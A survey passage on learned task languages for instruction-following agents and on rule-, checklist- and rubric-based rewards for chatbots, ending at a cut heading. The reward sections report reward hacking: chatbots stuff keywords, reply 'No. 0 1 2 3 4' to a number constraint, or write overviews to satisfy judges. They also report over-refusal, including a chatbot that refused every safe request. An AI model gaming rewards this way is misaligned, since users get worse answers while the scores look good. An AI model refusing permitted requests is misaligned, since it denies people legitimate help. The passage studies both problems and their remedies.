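An agent that follows LTL formulas can take on new tasks, but only with propositions that someone has already chosen. *Natural Language Instruction-following with Task-related Language Development and Translation* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced TALAR, a system that learns its own predicates from examples. It has three parts:

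- A generator takes the states before and after a task and describes the change in a short code, which Pang and colleagues call a task language.
- A translator turns an English sentence into the same code.
- A policy receives the current state and the code, but never the sentence.

TALAR is meant to remove differences between wordings of the same request before they reach the policy. The usual alternative is to give the policy an embedding of the sentence, but two wordings can have quite different embeddings, so the policy may treat them as two tasks.

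### A code for what changed

In one of the test environments, CLEVR-Robot, an agent pushes five coloured balls around. Each task is to move one ball in front of, behind, to the left of or to the right of another, which makes 5 × 4 × 4 = 80 possible goals. The generator learned from 100,000 examples, each with an earlier state, a final state and a sentence such as "Push the red ball in front of the blue ball."

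The code has 14 binary digits. Two networks each choose one of five slots, which are meant to stand for objects, and each choice takes five digits. The other four digits come from four more networks, the predicates, which each output 1 if some relation holds and 0 if it doesn't. This allows 2⁴ × 5 × 5 = 400 different codes, more than enough for 80 goals. No one specifies what the slots or predicates should mean.

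The generator learns them through a guessing game with another network, the receiver. The receiver gets the code and the beginning of the sentence, but not the states, and has to predict the next word. The penalty is

−log P(next word | code, previous words)

After "Push the", a receiver without the code can only guess among five colours, so it gives "red" a probability of 0.2, for a penalty of 1.61. If the code lets it raise that probability to 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.05. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the penalty, so the code comes to represent which ball moved and where it went. The code can't depend on whether the person said "push" or "can you push", because the generator receives only the states.

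Pang and colleagues first trained a separate agent that could reach every goal when it received the goal directly, and TALAR learned its language from examples that this agent produced. People could label existing recordings instead, but the recordings would have to include every kind of task.

### One instruction in three wordings

Suppose the generator's code for moving the red ball in front of the blue one is 1001 10000 00100. (These digits are made up.) The translator learns to predict this code from the sentence. It consists of BERT, a pretrained language model that produces an embedding, and a few extra layers that convert the embedding into a code. Here is what happens to three wordings:

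1. **"Push the red ball in front of the blue ball."** This wording was in the training examples. The translator outputs 1001 10000 00100, and the policy pushes the red ball.
2. **"Is there any red ball in front of the blue ball?"** This was also in the training examples, with the same goal. The translator outputs the same code, so the policy does exactly the same thing.
3. **"Keep the red ball in front of the blue ball."** This wording appeared only in the test. If the translator still outputs the right code, the policy can't tell the difference. If it gets one digit wrong, the code may describe another goal, or one the policy has never practised.

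The second wording is a question, and the person asking may only want an answer. TALAR moves the ball anyway, because every sentence in the examples counts as a command.

The policy learns with PPO while the translator stays fixed. The symbols specify the policy's task, but its reward still comes from a hand-written function that measures how much closer the ball has moved to its target and adds a bonus for success.

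### Success with familiar and new wordings

Pang and colleagues wrote 18 sentence patterns for each of the 80 goals, or 1,440 instructions, and used half for training and half for testing. In the other environment, FrankaKitchen, a robot arm has six tasks, such as opening a microwave. ChatGPT wrote 50 instructions for each task, 300 in total, with 240 of them for training. The paper reports 120 test instructions, although only 60 remain.

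The most detailed results are for CLEVR-Robot and come from an earlier version of the paper, *Natural Language-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Inside-out Task Language Development and Translation* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2023). In that version, the receiver filled in hidden words instead of predicting the next word, and the translator had a different design. The table shows success rates averaged over five training runs. The last column covers sentences with mistakes, such as "move red ball right green ball".

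| Input to the policy | Familiar wordings | New wordings | Wordings with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALAR's predicates | 99.9% | 78.3% | 76.3% |
| Learned binary code without predicates | 99.8% | 77.1% | 75.7% |
| Learned continuous code | 99.8% | 78.1% | 66.3% |
| A separate label for each sentence | 86.5% | 47.6% | 62.1% |
| BERT embedding, converted to binary digits | 64.0% | 64.2% | 67.8% |
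| BERT embedding, continuous | 60.7% | 54.0% | 57.5% |

The paper's headline gain for this environment, 13.4%, is the difference between TALAR's 99.9% and the 86.5% of an agent that has a separate label for every sentence. TALAR beat the better of the two agents with embeddings by 36 percentage points on familiar wordings and by 14 on new ones. For FrankaKitchen, Pang and colleagues report a gain of 63.2%.

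Embeddings did worse mainly because the wordings varied. The agent with continuous embeddings succeeded 95.3% of the time when training used a single sentence pattern. With five patterns, its success rate fell to 63.1%, while TALAR stayed at 100%.

However, the test of new wordings was fairly easy. Many of the new sentences only replaced "push" with "move" or "keep", and one test instruction in the kitchen was a training instruction without the word "please". The labels also carry no information about a new sentence's meaning, yet the agent that used them succeeded 47.6% of the time, so an agent can apparently complete a fair share of these tasks without knowing what the instruction means.

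### Whether the predicates were necessary

The second and third rows of the table come from versions of TALAR whose generator produced ordinary binary or continuous numbers instead of predicates and objects. These versions did almost as well. Predicates had a clear advantage only over continuous numbers, and only when the sentences contained errors. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning a compact code from examples of what the sentences describe, and little from the code's logical form.

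In another test in the kitchen environment, Pang and colleagues replaced the generator with a hand-designed code that numbered the six tasks. TALAR learned about as fast as this version and reached a similar success rate, which is good evidence that learning the symbols reduces performance very little. But numbering six tasks takes a person a minute, and with so few tasks the translator only has to sort sentences into six groups. The saving in manual work would matter more in an environment with hundreds of objects and relations, which they did not test.

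### What the predicates stood for

A person designing symbols for CLEVR-Robot would probably choose predicates such as inFrontOf(x, y), with the balls as their arguments. To find out what TALAR had learned, Pang and colleagues counted the colours of the destination balls in the examples where a predicate was 1. One predicate was mostly associated with blue and another with purple, but they couldn't clearly interpret a third.

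So at least two of the predicates had learned colours, which the object slots were supposed to represent. The guessing game allows this because the receiver can use the information wherever it appears among the 14 digits. The researchers considered the code "interpretable to some extend" [sic], but they neither asked other people to interpret it nor changed a digit to see how the behaviour changed. In the later version of the paper, they state that they don't investigate interpretability.

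The system is hard to correct because its learned predicates have no readable meaning. If Pradyot's sorting robot had learned to match sizes instead of colours, its teacher could have found the mistake in the formula. If TALAR's robot pushes a ball behind another instead of in front of it, the user can look up the code, 1011 10000 00100, but cannot tell which digit is wrong. They would have to add examples and train the translator again. Labelling one of the digits "blue", for example, might help, but only if someone checked that the label held in every situation.

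Researchers can also train a policy to predict symbols that are useful outside the policy. In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (2026), a robot's policy generates actions together with the predicates those actions should make true, in a form that a planner can use. Generating the predicates did not make the robot's control noticeably worse.

### Using the code for longer tasks

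Pang and colleagues also tested whether the code was useful for tasks with several goals. They trained a second policy that outputs a code every ten steps, which the original policy carries out. In CLEVR-Robot it had to arrange the balls so that ten statements were true at once, and in the kitchen it had to complete all six tasks.

This policy learned faster than one that chose from a list of English instructions, even though both used the same original policy to carry out their choices. If the list included several wordings of each goal, part of the advantage may have come from having fewer redundant options. A list with one sentence per goal would have been a better comparison.

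The experiment shows that TALAR can reuse its code for new combinations of familiar goals, but not that its predicates apply to new goals. All 80 goals were in the training examples, so even the ordinary tests covered only new wordings. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that the language comes from a fixed set of examples and can't be applied directly to an open environment.

### Combining anonymous symbols with logic

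In *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025) describe a system that did follow instructions for new goals. They trained an agent to pick up objects of six colours and three shapes. It learned nine sets of Q-values, one for each colour and each shape. A language model then translated instructions into formulas over these sets, which were identified to it only as Symbol_0 to Symbol_8.

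The language model learned the meanings by trial and error. For each instruction it suggested ten formulas, and the agent tried each one in 100 episodes. If a formula succeeded at least 92% of the time, it became an example for later translations.

The agent can calculate the Q-values for a formula without further training. It takes the lower of two values for "and" and the higher for "or". For "not", it subtracts the value from the sum of the highest and lowest possible values. Suppose the right object has a value of 2 and a wrong one 0, and the instruction is to pick up a red object that is not a ball. A red key and a red ball both score 2 for "red". For "not a ball", the key scores 2 + 0 − 0 = 2 and the ball scores 2 + 0 − 2 = 0. The lower value is therefore 2 for the key and 0 for the ball, so the agent goes to the key.

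The agent reached a 92% success rate on 162 tasks, matching an agent given the correct formulas. An agent with sentence embeddings reached about 80% after the same total of 21 million steps. The agent with formulas had used 19 million of those steps to learn the Q-values. When Cohen and colleagues trained on half of the tasks, their agent did about as well on the other half, while the agent with embeddings did clearly worse. With GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, their system did no better than the agent with embeddings.

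The symbols' names were hidden only from the language model. The researchers had chosen the nine attributes, so they could read every formula by putting the names back. Their results support using symbols that can be combined by logical rules, but do not show that an agent can discover such symbols without a person.

### Sentence embeddings with better learners

Embeddings have also improved since TALAR. In *DAIL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of multiple wordings in a grid with ten goals, with numbers in place of sentences. Each test used 1,024 recorded episodes. A standard learner usually reached the right goal when there were fewer than 16 instructions, but success fell sharply with 512, which left only two episodes per instruction on average. A network twice as large didn't solve the problem.

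DAIL keeps the embeddings but trains them so that each sentence's embedding resembles the episodes it describes. It also predicts the whole distribution of possible returns, not just the average, which makes tasks easier to tell apart. On unfamiliar tasks in BabyAI, a grid world with English instructions, it succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the best alternative. TALAR's comparison therefore doesn't rule out embeddings in general. Unlike DAIL and TALAR's generator, the baselines in that comparison didn't learn from the connection between sentences and what happens in an episode.

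Larger models haven't removed the problem either. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested seven versions of vision-language-action models with 4,092 rewordings of ten instructions. Success fell by 22 to 52 percentage points, and in 80% to 96% of the failures the robot's path suggested it had misidentified the task. All ten tasks start from the same scene, so a robot has to use the instruction to know which task to do. This matters because *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that some models seem robust to rewording only because they ignore the instruction.

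The problem may be how the policy uses the embedding. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that the language model preserves the task information, but the part that produces the actions handles it badly. Replacing a single internal feature raised success from 60% to 96%. This supports the original argument for TALAR, that the policy needs a simpler input.

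### Discrete codes for a robot arm

In *CoBoVLA*, Arora, Agarwal and Agrawal (2026) returned to learned symbols for the same ten tasks. Their system translates an instruction into six codes, each from a set of 32, and only the translator receives the words. They trained the translator on 27,222 paraphrases, and they trained the rest of the robot's policy by imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

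The robot succeeded on 91.4% of attempts with the original instructions and 81.1% with the rewordings from LIBERO-Para. On a sample of 200 rewordings, it succeeded on 78.5%. SmolVLA, which maps the words directly to actions, reached 8%, or 36.5% after training on the same paraphrases. A version of CoBoVLA with continuous numbers in place of the codes reached 65.5%, compared with 77% for the discrete version. Arora and colleagues trained each version only once, and the difference was much smaller in TALAR, so it is unclear how much discrete codes help in general.

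Five of CoBoVLA's six codes represent the goal and the other represents the object. Although nobody named the codes, they were useful for finding mistakes. When the instruction called the cabinet a "sideboard", the translator usually output the codes for putting the bowl on the plate, and the robot did that. A person who knows the codes for the ten tasks could notice this mistake before the robot moves. When the codes were correct, the robot succeeded 91.0% of the time, so most of the drop in success from rewording instructions came from the translator.

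With only ten tasks, however, a program could find the most similar original instruction and give that to an ordinary policy. Arora and colleagues mention this simpler method but did not test it. Its advantage would be that the symbols are English sentences.

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) found that one of their robots turned on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". They tested many wordings and had a language model summarise the results as 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping the word "plate" instead of "dish". Another model uses these rules to rewrite each instruction, while the policy stays unchanged. On 12 tasks not used to derive the rules, rewriting raised success by 16% to 27% relative to the original wordings, depending on how people or models had phrased the instructions.

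A person can read both the rules and the rewritten instruction, unlike TALAR's 14 digits. But the rules can't fix every problem with the policy. Calling an eggplant "purple" raised success by 61 percentage points on one task and lowered it by 30 on another, so no fixed rule about that word would work for both.

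## Written behaviour rules in the training of chatbots

TALAR learned predicates that had no human-readable names, whereas companies that train chatbots already have policies written in plain language and need to turn them into a reward. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this for unsafe requests. The method splits a policy into propositions about a reply, such as "the reply contains a short apology", and a language model estimates whether each one is true. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI has used the method since launching GPT-4. Other researchers have since extended the idea to almost any request, and found chatbots that pass the checks without doing what the person wanted.

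### From a safety policy to propositions

Mu and colleagues found that the people whose ratings train a reward model fill gaps in their instructions with their own views. In one experiment, some raters preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries. A change of policy can also require new ratings. An earlier alternative, Constitutional AI, gave a language model general principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful", but left the definition of "harmful" to the model.

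The policy in the experiments covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigns each request one of three types of reply:

- **Hard refusal:** a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help, with nothing added.
- **Soft refusal:** an apology that acknowledges the person's emotional state and encourages them to seek help. This is for people who want to harm themselves.
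- **Compliance:** a full answer. This applies to safe requests, including ones that only sound unsafe, such as asking whether a text is hateful.

Mu and colleagues wrote 21 propositions, along with rules that use them to sort replies into five classes, from "ideal" to "contains disallowed content". The same proposition can count for or against a reply. Encouraging the user to seek professional help, for example, is required in a soft refusal but undesirable in a hard one.

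### The reward of two refusals

A language model, the grader, answers yes or no to each proposition. The system uses the probability of "yes", not just the answer, and calculates

total reward = R + Σ wᵢ φᵢ

Here R is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. Each φᵢ is the probability of a proposition or a class, and wᵢ is its weight.

Suppose a user asks for malicious code. Reply A is "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Reply B also refuses, but calls the request reprehensible and explains why at length. For reply A, the grader might give probabilities of 0.98 for an apology, 0.99 for a refusal, 0.96 for no additional content and 0.97 for no judgemental language. Their product, 0.90, is the probability that the reply is ideal. The system calculates the probabilities of the other classes similarly and scales the results so that they add up to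 1. The probabilities below are made up, but the weights are those Mu and colleagues set by hand in one experiment.

| Class | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Acceptable, with flaws in style | 1/3 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Unacceptable | −1/3 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Illogical | −1/3 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Contains disallowed content | −1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| **Rule-based reward** | | **0.90** | **−0.31** |

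If the reward model scores the more detailed reply higher, giving A 1.0 and B 2.5, the totals are 1.90 and 2.19. Reply B still has the higher total, so the chatbot learns to lecture. With weights ten times as large, the totals are 10.0 and −0.6, and A has the higher total. In the experiments, making the weights in the table ten times as large also helped, raising the share of replies with the ideal style from 2.9% to 67.5% for requests that called for a hard refusal.

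In their main method, Mu and colleagues fit the weights to examples. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four replies of known quality, such as one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one with disallowed content. The penalty for a pair of replies is

max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse reply − total reward of the better reply)

The loss is 1.29 when the better reply totals 1.90 and the worse one 2.19, and it is zero once the better reply leads by at least 1. Fitted weights raised the share of ideal refusals to 76.7%. There are at most 23 weights, so fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts for each type of reply are enough.

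### Readable rules and a neural grader

The symbolic parts of this reward are the list of propositions, the rules that define the classes and the weighted sum. A person can read them, see which proposition caused a reply to lose reward, and change a single rule. But a neural network still classifies replies as judgemental or not, and nobody can read the basis for its classification in the same way. This grader corresponds to the labelling function in a reward machine. *Autorubric* (2026) describes rewards of this kind as "interpretable but not deterministically verifiable".

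The researchers labelled 518 replies by hand to tune and test the grader's prompts. The largest grader, a model about the size of GPT-4, was right 94% of the time on average. It recognised insults with 99% accuracy, but was only 83% accurate at judging whether a reply fully complied with the request. The smallest grader was right 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. Chatbots trained with smaller graders refused more safe requests but were about as safe.

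### Comparison with human safety ratings

Mu and colleagues compared three chatbots. The first learned only from ratings of helpfulness. The second also learned from safety ratings by people who had worked with similar policies for months. The third used the rule-based reward instead of the safety ratings. Members of the research team then judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

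| Training | Replies without disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it treats both kinds of mistake as equally important. A company that mainly wants to prevent unsafe replies might still prefer human ratings. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the chatbot trained with human ratings produced disallowed content in 0.2% of its replies, compared with 4.0% for the chatbot trained with rule-based rewards.

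The human ratings also had to be fixed, because the first chatbot trained on them refused every safe request in the evaluation. Only a third of the safe prompts in the data came with a refusal that raters had marked as bad, so the reward model had not learned that refusing them was a mistake. The researchers discovered this after training, added more examples of bad refusals and trained again. The table shows the retrained chatbot. Under the rule-based reward, the chatbot loses reward whenever the grader detects a refusal of a safe request.

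Tests with a smaller chatbot show what the different parts contribute:

- When the researchers added the rules to the reward model trained on human safety ratings, over-refusals fell by 16 percentage points.
- When they used only the rules for safety prompts, without the helpfulness score, over-refusals rose slightly.
- When the chatbot only imitated the ideal replies and received no rule-based reward, its safety improved moderately, but less than with the full method.
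- When they cut the human safety data to 518 replies, the number they had labelled for the grader, the chatbot did slightly worse than the one with rules on both safety and over-refusal.

Rules are harder to write for subjective tasks. For writing a good essay, for example, Mu and colleagues suggest using a rule to forbid slang and leaving overall coherence to human ratings.

### A checklist for every request

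OpenAI's propositions applied to one policy, but in 2025 several groups had language models write a separate set of criteria, usually called a checklist or rubric, for every request. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) did this for 130,000 instructions. If a user asks for a Spanish translation of a sentence, for instance, the criteria are that the text is in Spanish and that the translation is accurate and complete.

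A large language model scores the reply on each item 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the system averages the scores. If a program can check the item exactly, the program's result counts for half of the item's score. The weighted average over all items determines which of two replies is better. The chatbot then learns from these pairs with DPO, which trains directly on better and worse replies without a separate reward model.

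The researchers also trained the same chatbot on pairs chosen by two learned reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and on pairs chosen by the same judge without a checklist. The first three tests in the table contain detailed constraints, and the last two contain general requests.

| Test | Before training | Skywork | ArmoRM | Judge without checklist | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 75.0 | 75.8 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 77.3 |
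| InFoBench | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 28.8 | 36.2 |

Only the checklists improved every score, and they did best on all three tests with constraints. Skywork did better on general requests, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the table does not fully support the paper's title. The checklists' gain on IFEval also depends on a lenient version of the test, which tidies up replies before checking them. On the strict version, checklists raised the score only from 72.5 to 72.6, although both reward models lowered it.

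The most informative comparison used the same large model as a judge without the checklist, which improved none of the scores. The benefit therefore came from dividing the request into questions and not only from using a large judge. Grading all the replies took considerable computing time, about four days on eight graphics processors.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for questions in medicine and science. If cⱼ is 1 when a reply meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, the reward is

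Σ wⱼ cⱼ / Σ wⱼ

One study tested chatbots on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Chatbots trained with a judge that rated whole replies from 1 to 10 scored 23.9%, or 31.7% if the judge also received a reference answer. Those trained with rubrics scored 35.9%. The comparison did not include a learned reward model.

Gunjal and colleagues got that best result, and better results overall, by giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating instead of using the formula. A person can still read the criteria in this version, but can't see how the judge combines them.

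### Constraints that a program can check

Code can check some instructions without a judge, such as a request for an answer in under 100 words. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, added such constraints to ordinary requests and rewarded a chatbot for each one it met. This reward is entirely symbolic, because a program also determines whether each proposition is true.

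Training on the 25 types of constraint in IFEval and 29 new ones raised the score of a small chatbot from the Tülu family from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, which has 58 other types. The chatbot improved on types it had not been trained on, so it had learned something about following constraints in general.

Most requests also include conditions that code can't check, such as a friendly tone. *VerIF* (2025) combined code checks with checks by a language model. With both, its chatbot scored 84.5% on IFEval and 72% on CFBench, a broader test. Without the language model's checks, the scores fell to 74.7% and 59%. Without the code checks, IFEval fell to 76.2%, but CFBench rose slightly, to 73%.

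### Replies that meet every constraint except the purpose

In one prompt, Pyatkin and colleagues asked a trained chatbot how much a flower shop should lower its prices to maximise profit. They also required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and certain keywords, such as "shoulder" and "interview". The chatbot kept repeating the keywords in bold type and never answered the question. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means increasing the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

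Large commercial models can also meet a written constraint while giving a worse answer. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request, and three language models rated the quality of its answer at 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the researchers added the condition that the reply must contain exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and its quality score fell to 2.00. IFBench counts this reply as a success. Among the leading models they tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers.

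Both groups propose a remedy. Pyatkin and colleagues bring back a learned reward model. A reply that meets at least one constraint gains 1 point if the reward model scores it above 7 and loses half a point if the score is 7 or lower.

Yoon and colleagues avoid a second model with a method called CALIF. It measures how probable a reply is, per token (a word or part of a word), when the original chatbot is given the request without the constraints. By this measure, a string of keywords is a very improbable answer to a question about flowers. The original chatbot's reply to the full prompt sets the lower limit of the desired range, and its reply to the request alone sets the upper limit. A reply within the range gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets a constraint. A reply below the range gets only the reward from the code. A reply above the range gets nothing, because rewarding probability without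 a limit had led chatbots to repeat predictable phrases.

In the table, Pyatkin and colleagues measure quality by AlpacaEval score, while Yoon and colleagues use a language model's rating from 1 to 10, averaged over five chatbots.

| Reward | Pyatkin: IFBench | Pyatkin: quality | Yoon: IFBench | Yoon: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.5 | 33.5 | 27.0 | 4.51 |
| Code only | 44.6 | 21.3 | 44.9 | 2.96 |
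| Code with remedy | 30.0 | 31.6 | 34.6 | 4.59 |

The remedies restored most or all of the quality but removed more than half of the gain on IFBench. Some of that loss doesn't matter, because some of the original gain came from replies like the list of keywords. CALIF also helped with constraints that code can't check. On three tests scored with rubrics, it improved on the original chatbots in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training with code alone did so in 14.

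### Judges that give credit too easily

Chatbots can still exploit rubrics, though this seems harder because a language model can detect a nonsensical reply. In early trials with checklists, chatbots sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself, so the researchers added an item to every checklist requiring the reply to address the request directly and without irrelevant material. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) also added criteria against reward hacking. Its full method, which includes a judge trained on human assessments, raised Llama 4 Maverick's score by 6.7 percentage points on a test with expert-written rubrics.

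Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a chatbot's progress is real. Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that three stronger models all rejected. With the weak judge GPT-4o-mini, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

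The judge made three kinds of mistake about equally often. It accepted replies that met only part of a criterion, treated implied points as stated, and accepted related points in place of the required ones. The stronger judge made only a seventh as many mistakes, in about the same proportions.

### What the rubric leaves out

A stronger judge can't penalise faults that the rubric doesn't mention. After training a chatbot on medicine with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three reference models to compare it with the original. The models preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained chatbot's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

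One possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% depended on whether the content was correct or whether the reply left out something undesirable. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. This fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by training with differently weighted rubrics. Their reference models are also language models, although they agreed with medical and scientific experts about as often as such experts agree with each other.

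With a weighted sum, a reply can also score well without meeting the most important criterion. Suppose a rubric about chest pain gives 5 points for advising the user to call an ambulance and 2 points each for four easy criteria, such as clear language. A reply without the advice can still earn 8 of 13 points, while one with the advice and a single easy criterion earns only 7. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria so that a group counts only if the reply meets all of them. A reply without the ambulance advice then earns nothing for the easy criteria in the same group.

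### Changing the criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly leaves out 30% to 50% of the scoring criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary to seem well organised, then no longer earns a reward every time. All replies to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so they can still be compared fairly.

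A stronger judge that played no part in training scored the chatbots. On science questions, the largest chatbot's score peaked at 67.5% after about 200 steps and then fell by more than 20 points, even as its score from the training judge kept rising. Leaving out half the criteria raised its average score over the last 200 of 600 steps from 50.4% to 57.4%. On medical questions, the gain was smaller, from 28.2% to 30.1%.

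Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping the ordinary training at its peak would have given a better science chatbot than continuing to the end with dropout. But the training judge gives no sign that the peak has passed, and Yang and colleagues' stronger judge costs 20 times as much.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires fewer resources. They have the chatbot write replies with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those replies drops when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the chatbot learns to write such replies without the rubric. In all four main runs, the drop was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the reference models gave their highest scores, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

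Other researchers change how the scores are combined or repair the rubric. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed points with a statistical model that estimates how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good replies from bad ones. This raised the average score by 1.7 points over the standard method, but it is no longer possible to see how much each criterion counts just by looking at its assigned points. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts.

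Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also address missing criteria. They use overall preferences between replies to find aspects of quality that the rubric doesn't cover, then add these to the rubric. In their experiments, this generally led to better replies than a single reward or a simple combination of several. People can also read the new criteria to see part of the reason for those preferences.

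## Readable reward functions compared with neural reward models

Rubrics score text, but for robots and games, researchers have written readable reward functions as program code or decision trees and tested both against neural reward models on the same tasks. Reward code performed much better than the neural models, mainly because a language model contributed knowledge that they lacked. Decision trees trained on the same comparisons as the neural models usually performed about as well or worse.

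### How Eureka writes reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had GPT-4 write reward functions for simulated robots. GPT-4 receives a description of the task in English and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward code. The system then works in a loop:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python.
2. An agent trains with each of them, using PPO.
3. A fitness function scores the trained agents. This is a simple measure of success written by a person, such as 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 if it didn't.
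4. A program summarises how the fitness and each part of the best reward function changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 new versions of that function.

The loop runs five times, and Ma and colleagues repeated the whole process five times, so each task took 400 training runs.

One of their examples is for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a target orientation. After GPT-4's revisions, the code looks like this, slightly simplified:

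```
rotation = exp(-30 * rotation_error)
closeness = exp(-10 * distance_to_nearest_fingertip)
if speed > 0.5:
    spin_penalty = exp(-5 * (speed - 0.5))
else:
    spin_penalty = 0
reward = 0.5 * rotation + 0.3 * closeness - 0.2 * spin_penalty
```

The first two terms are 1 when the orientation is right and a fingertip is at the object, and they fall towards 0 as the errors grow. GPT-4's first version had no penalty and added the distance itself to the reward, so the reward would have increased as the fingers moved away from the object. The revision corrected this.

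The penalty still looks wrong. Suppose the rotation error and the distance are both 0.05, so that rotation is 0.22 and closeness is 0.61. At a spin speed of 0.6, the penalty is 0.61 and the reward is 0.17. At a speed of 1.5, the penalty is only 0.007 and the reward rises to 0.29. The name suggests that the penalty should grow with speed, but above the threshold it shrinks. This may not have hurt, since the hand has to turn the object anyway, but anyone who knows Python can find the discrepancy without training an agent.

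Agents trained on Eureka's rewards did at least as well as those trained on expert-written rewards on 24 of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The loop contributed to these results. Two rounds of 16 functions worked better than 32 functions written at once, and leaving out the details about each part of the reward lowered the average score on nine of the tasks by 28.6%.

None of these experiments included a neural reward model, and the experts' rewards were also programs with access to the simulator's state. The results therefore show that GPT-4 can find better reward code than an expert when it has hundreds of training runs to learn from, but not that code is better than other kinds of reward function.

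### Newer systems for writing reward code

Rewriting a reward function can remove a part of the code that worked. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps the parts of its reward functions in a shared pool and builds each function as a weighted sum of some of them. If a round of changes makes the results much worse, the system restores the previous pool.

The researchers compared MLREF with Eureka and RF-Agent, a system that searches through possible reward functions, on 17 tasks. All three used the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and had about the same number of training runs. For seven of the tasks, the researchers scaled the scores so that an agent rewarded only by the simple success measure got 0 and an agent with an expert's reward got 1. MLREF averaged 3.3 on this scale, RF-Agent 2.6 and Eureka 2.1. On the other ten tasks, MLREF averaged 0.71, RF-Agent 0.65 and Eureka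 0.66. However, Eureka had the best result on eight of the 17 tasks, MLREF on six and RF-Agent on three. MLREF's higher averages came largely from big gains on a few tasks, such as opening a cabinet.

In *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Mo (2026) also works on the parts of a reward function separately and tunes the numbers in each part with a statistical search. Mo reports better performance than earlier systems on Eureka's 29 tasks, with fewer resource-intensive evaluations.

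Eureka gets easily overlooked help from its fitness function, because someone has to define success before the search can start. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) instead has language models derive the measures of success from an English description of the system and the goal, without the source code. The best rewards were comparable to Eureka's or better, but the average candidate failed, so a user has to run the system several times and select the best result.

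The structure of reward code is often easier to write than its numbers. *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2022) lets a person write a program that lists the relevant events, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door, with the rewards left blank. The method then infers the rewards from an expert's demonstrations. The person can also set constraints, for example that the rewards for picking up and dropping the key must sum to zero or less. A similar constraint would have ruled out the loop in ARM-FM's reward machine for the robot arm.

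Zhou and Li report that their programs did significantly better than existing methods for learning rewards from demonstrations. But those methods had to infer the stages of the task, while a person had already written them down for Zhou and Li's programs.

### Forty-nine comparisons against 15,000

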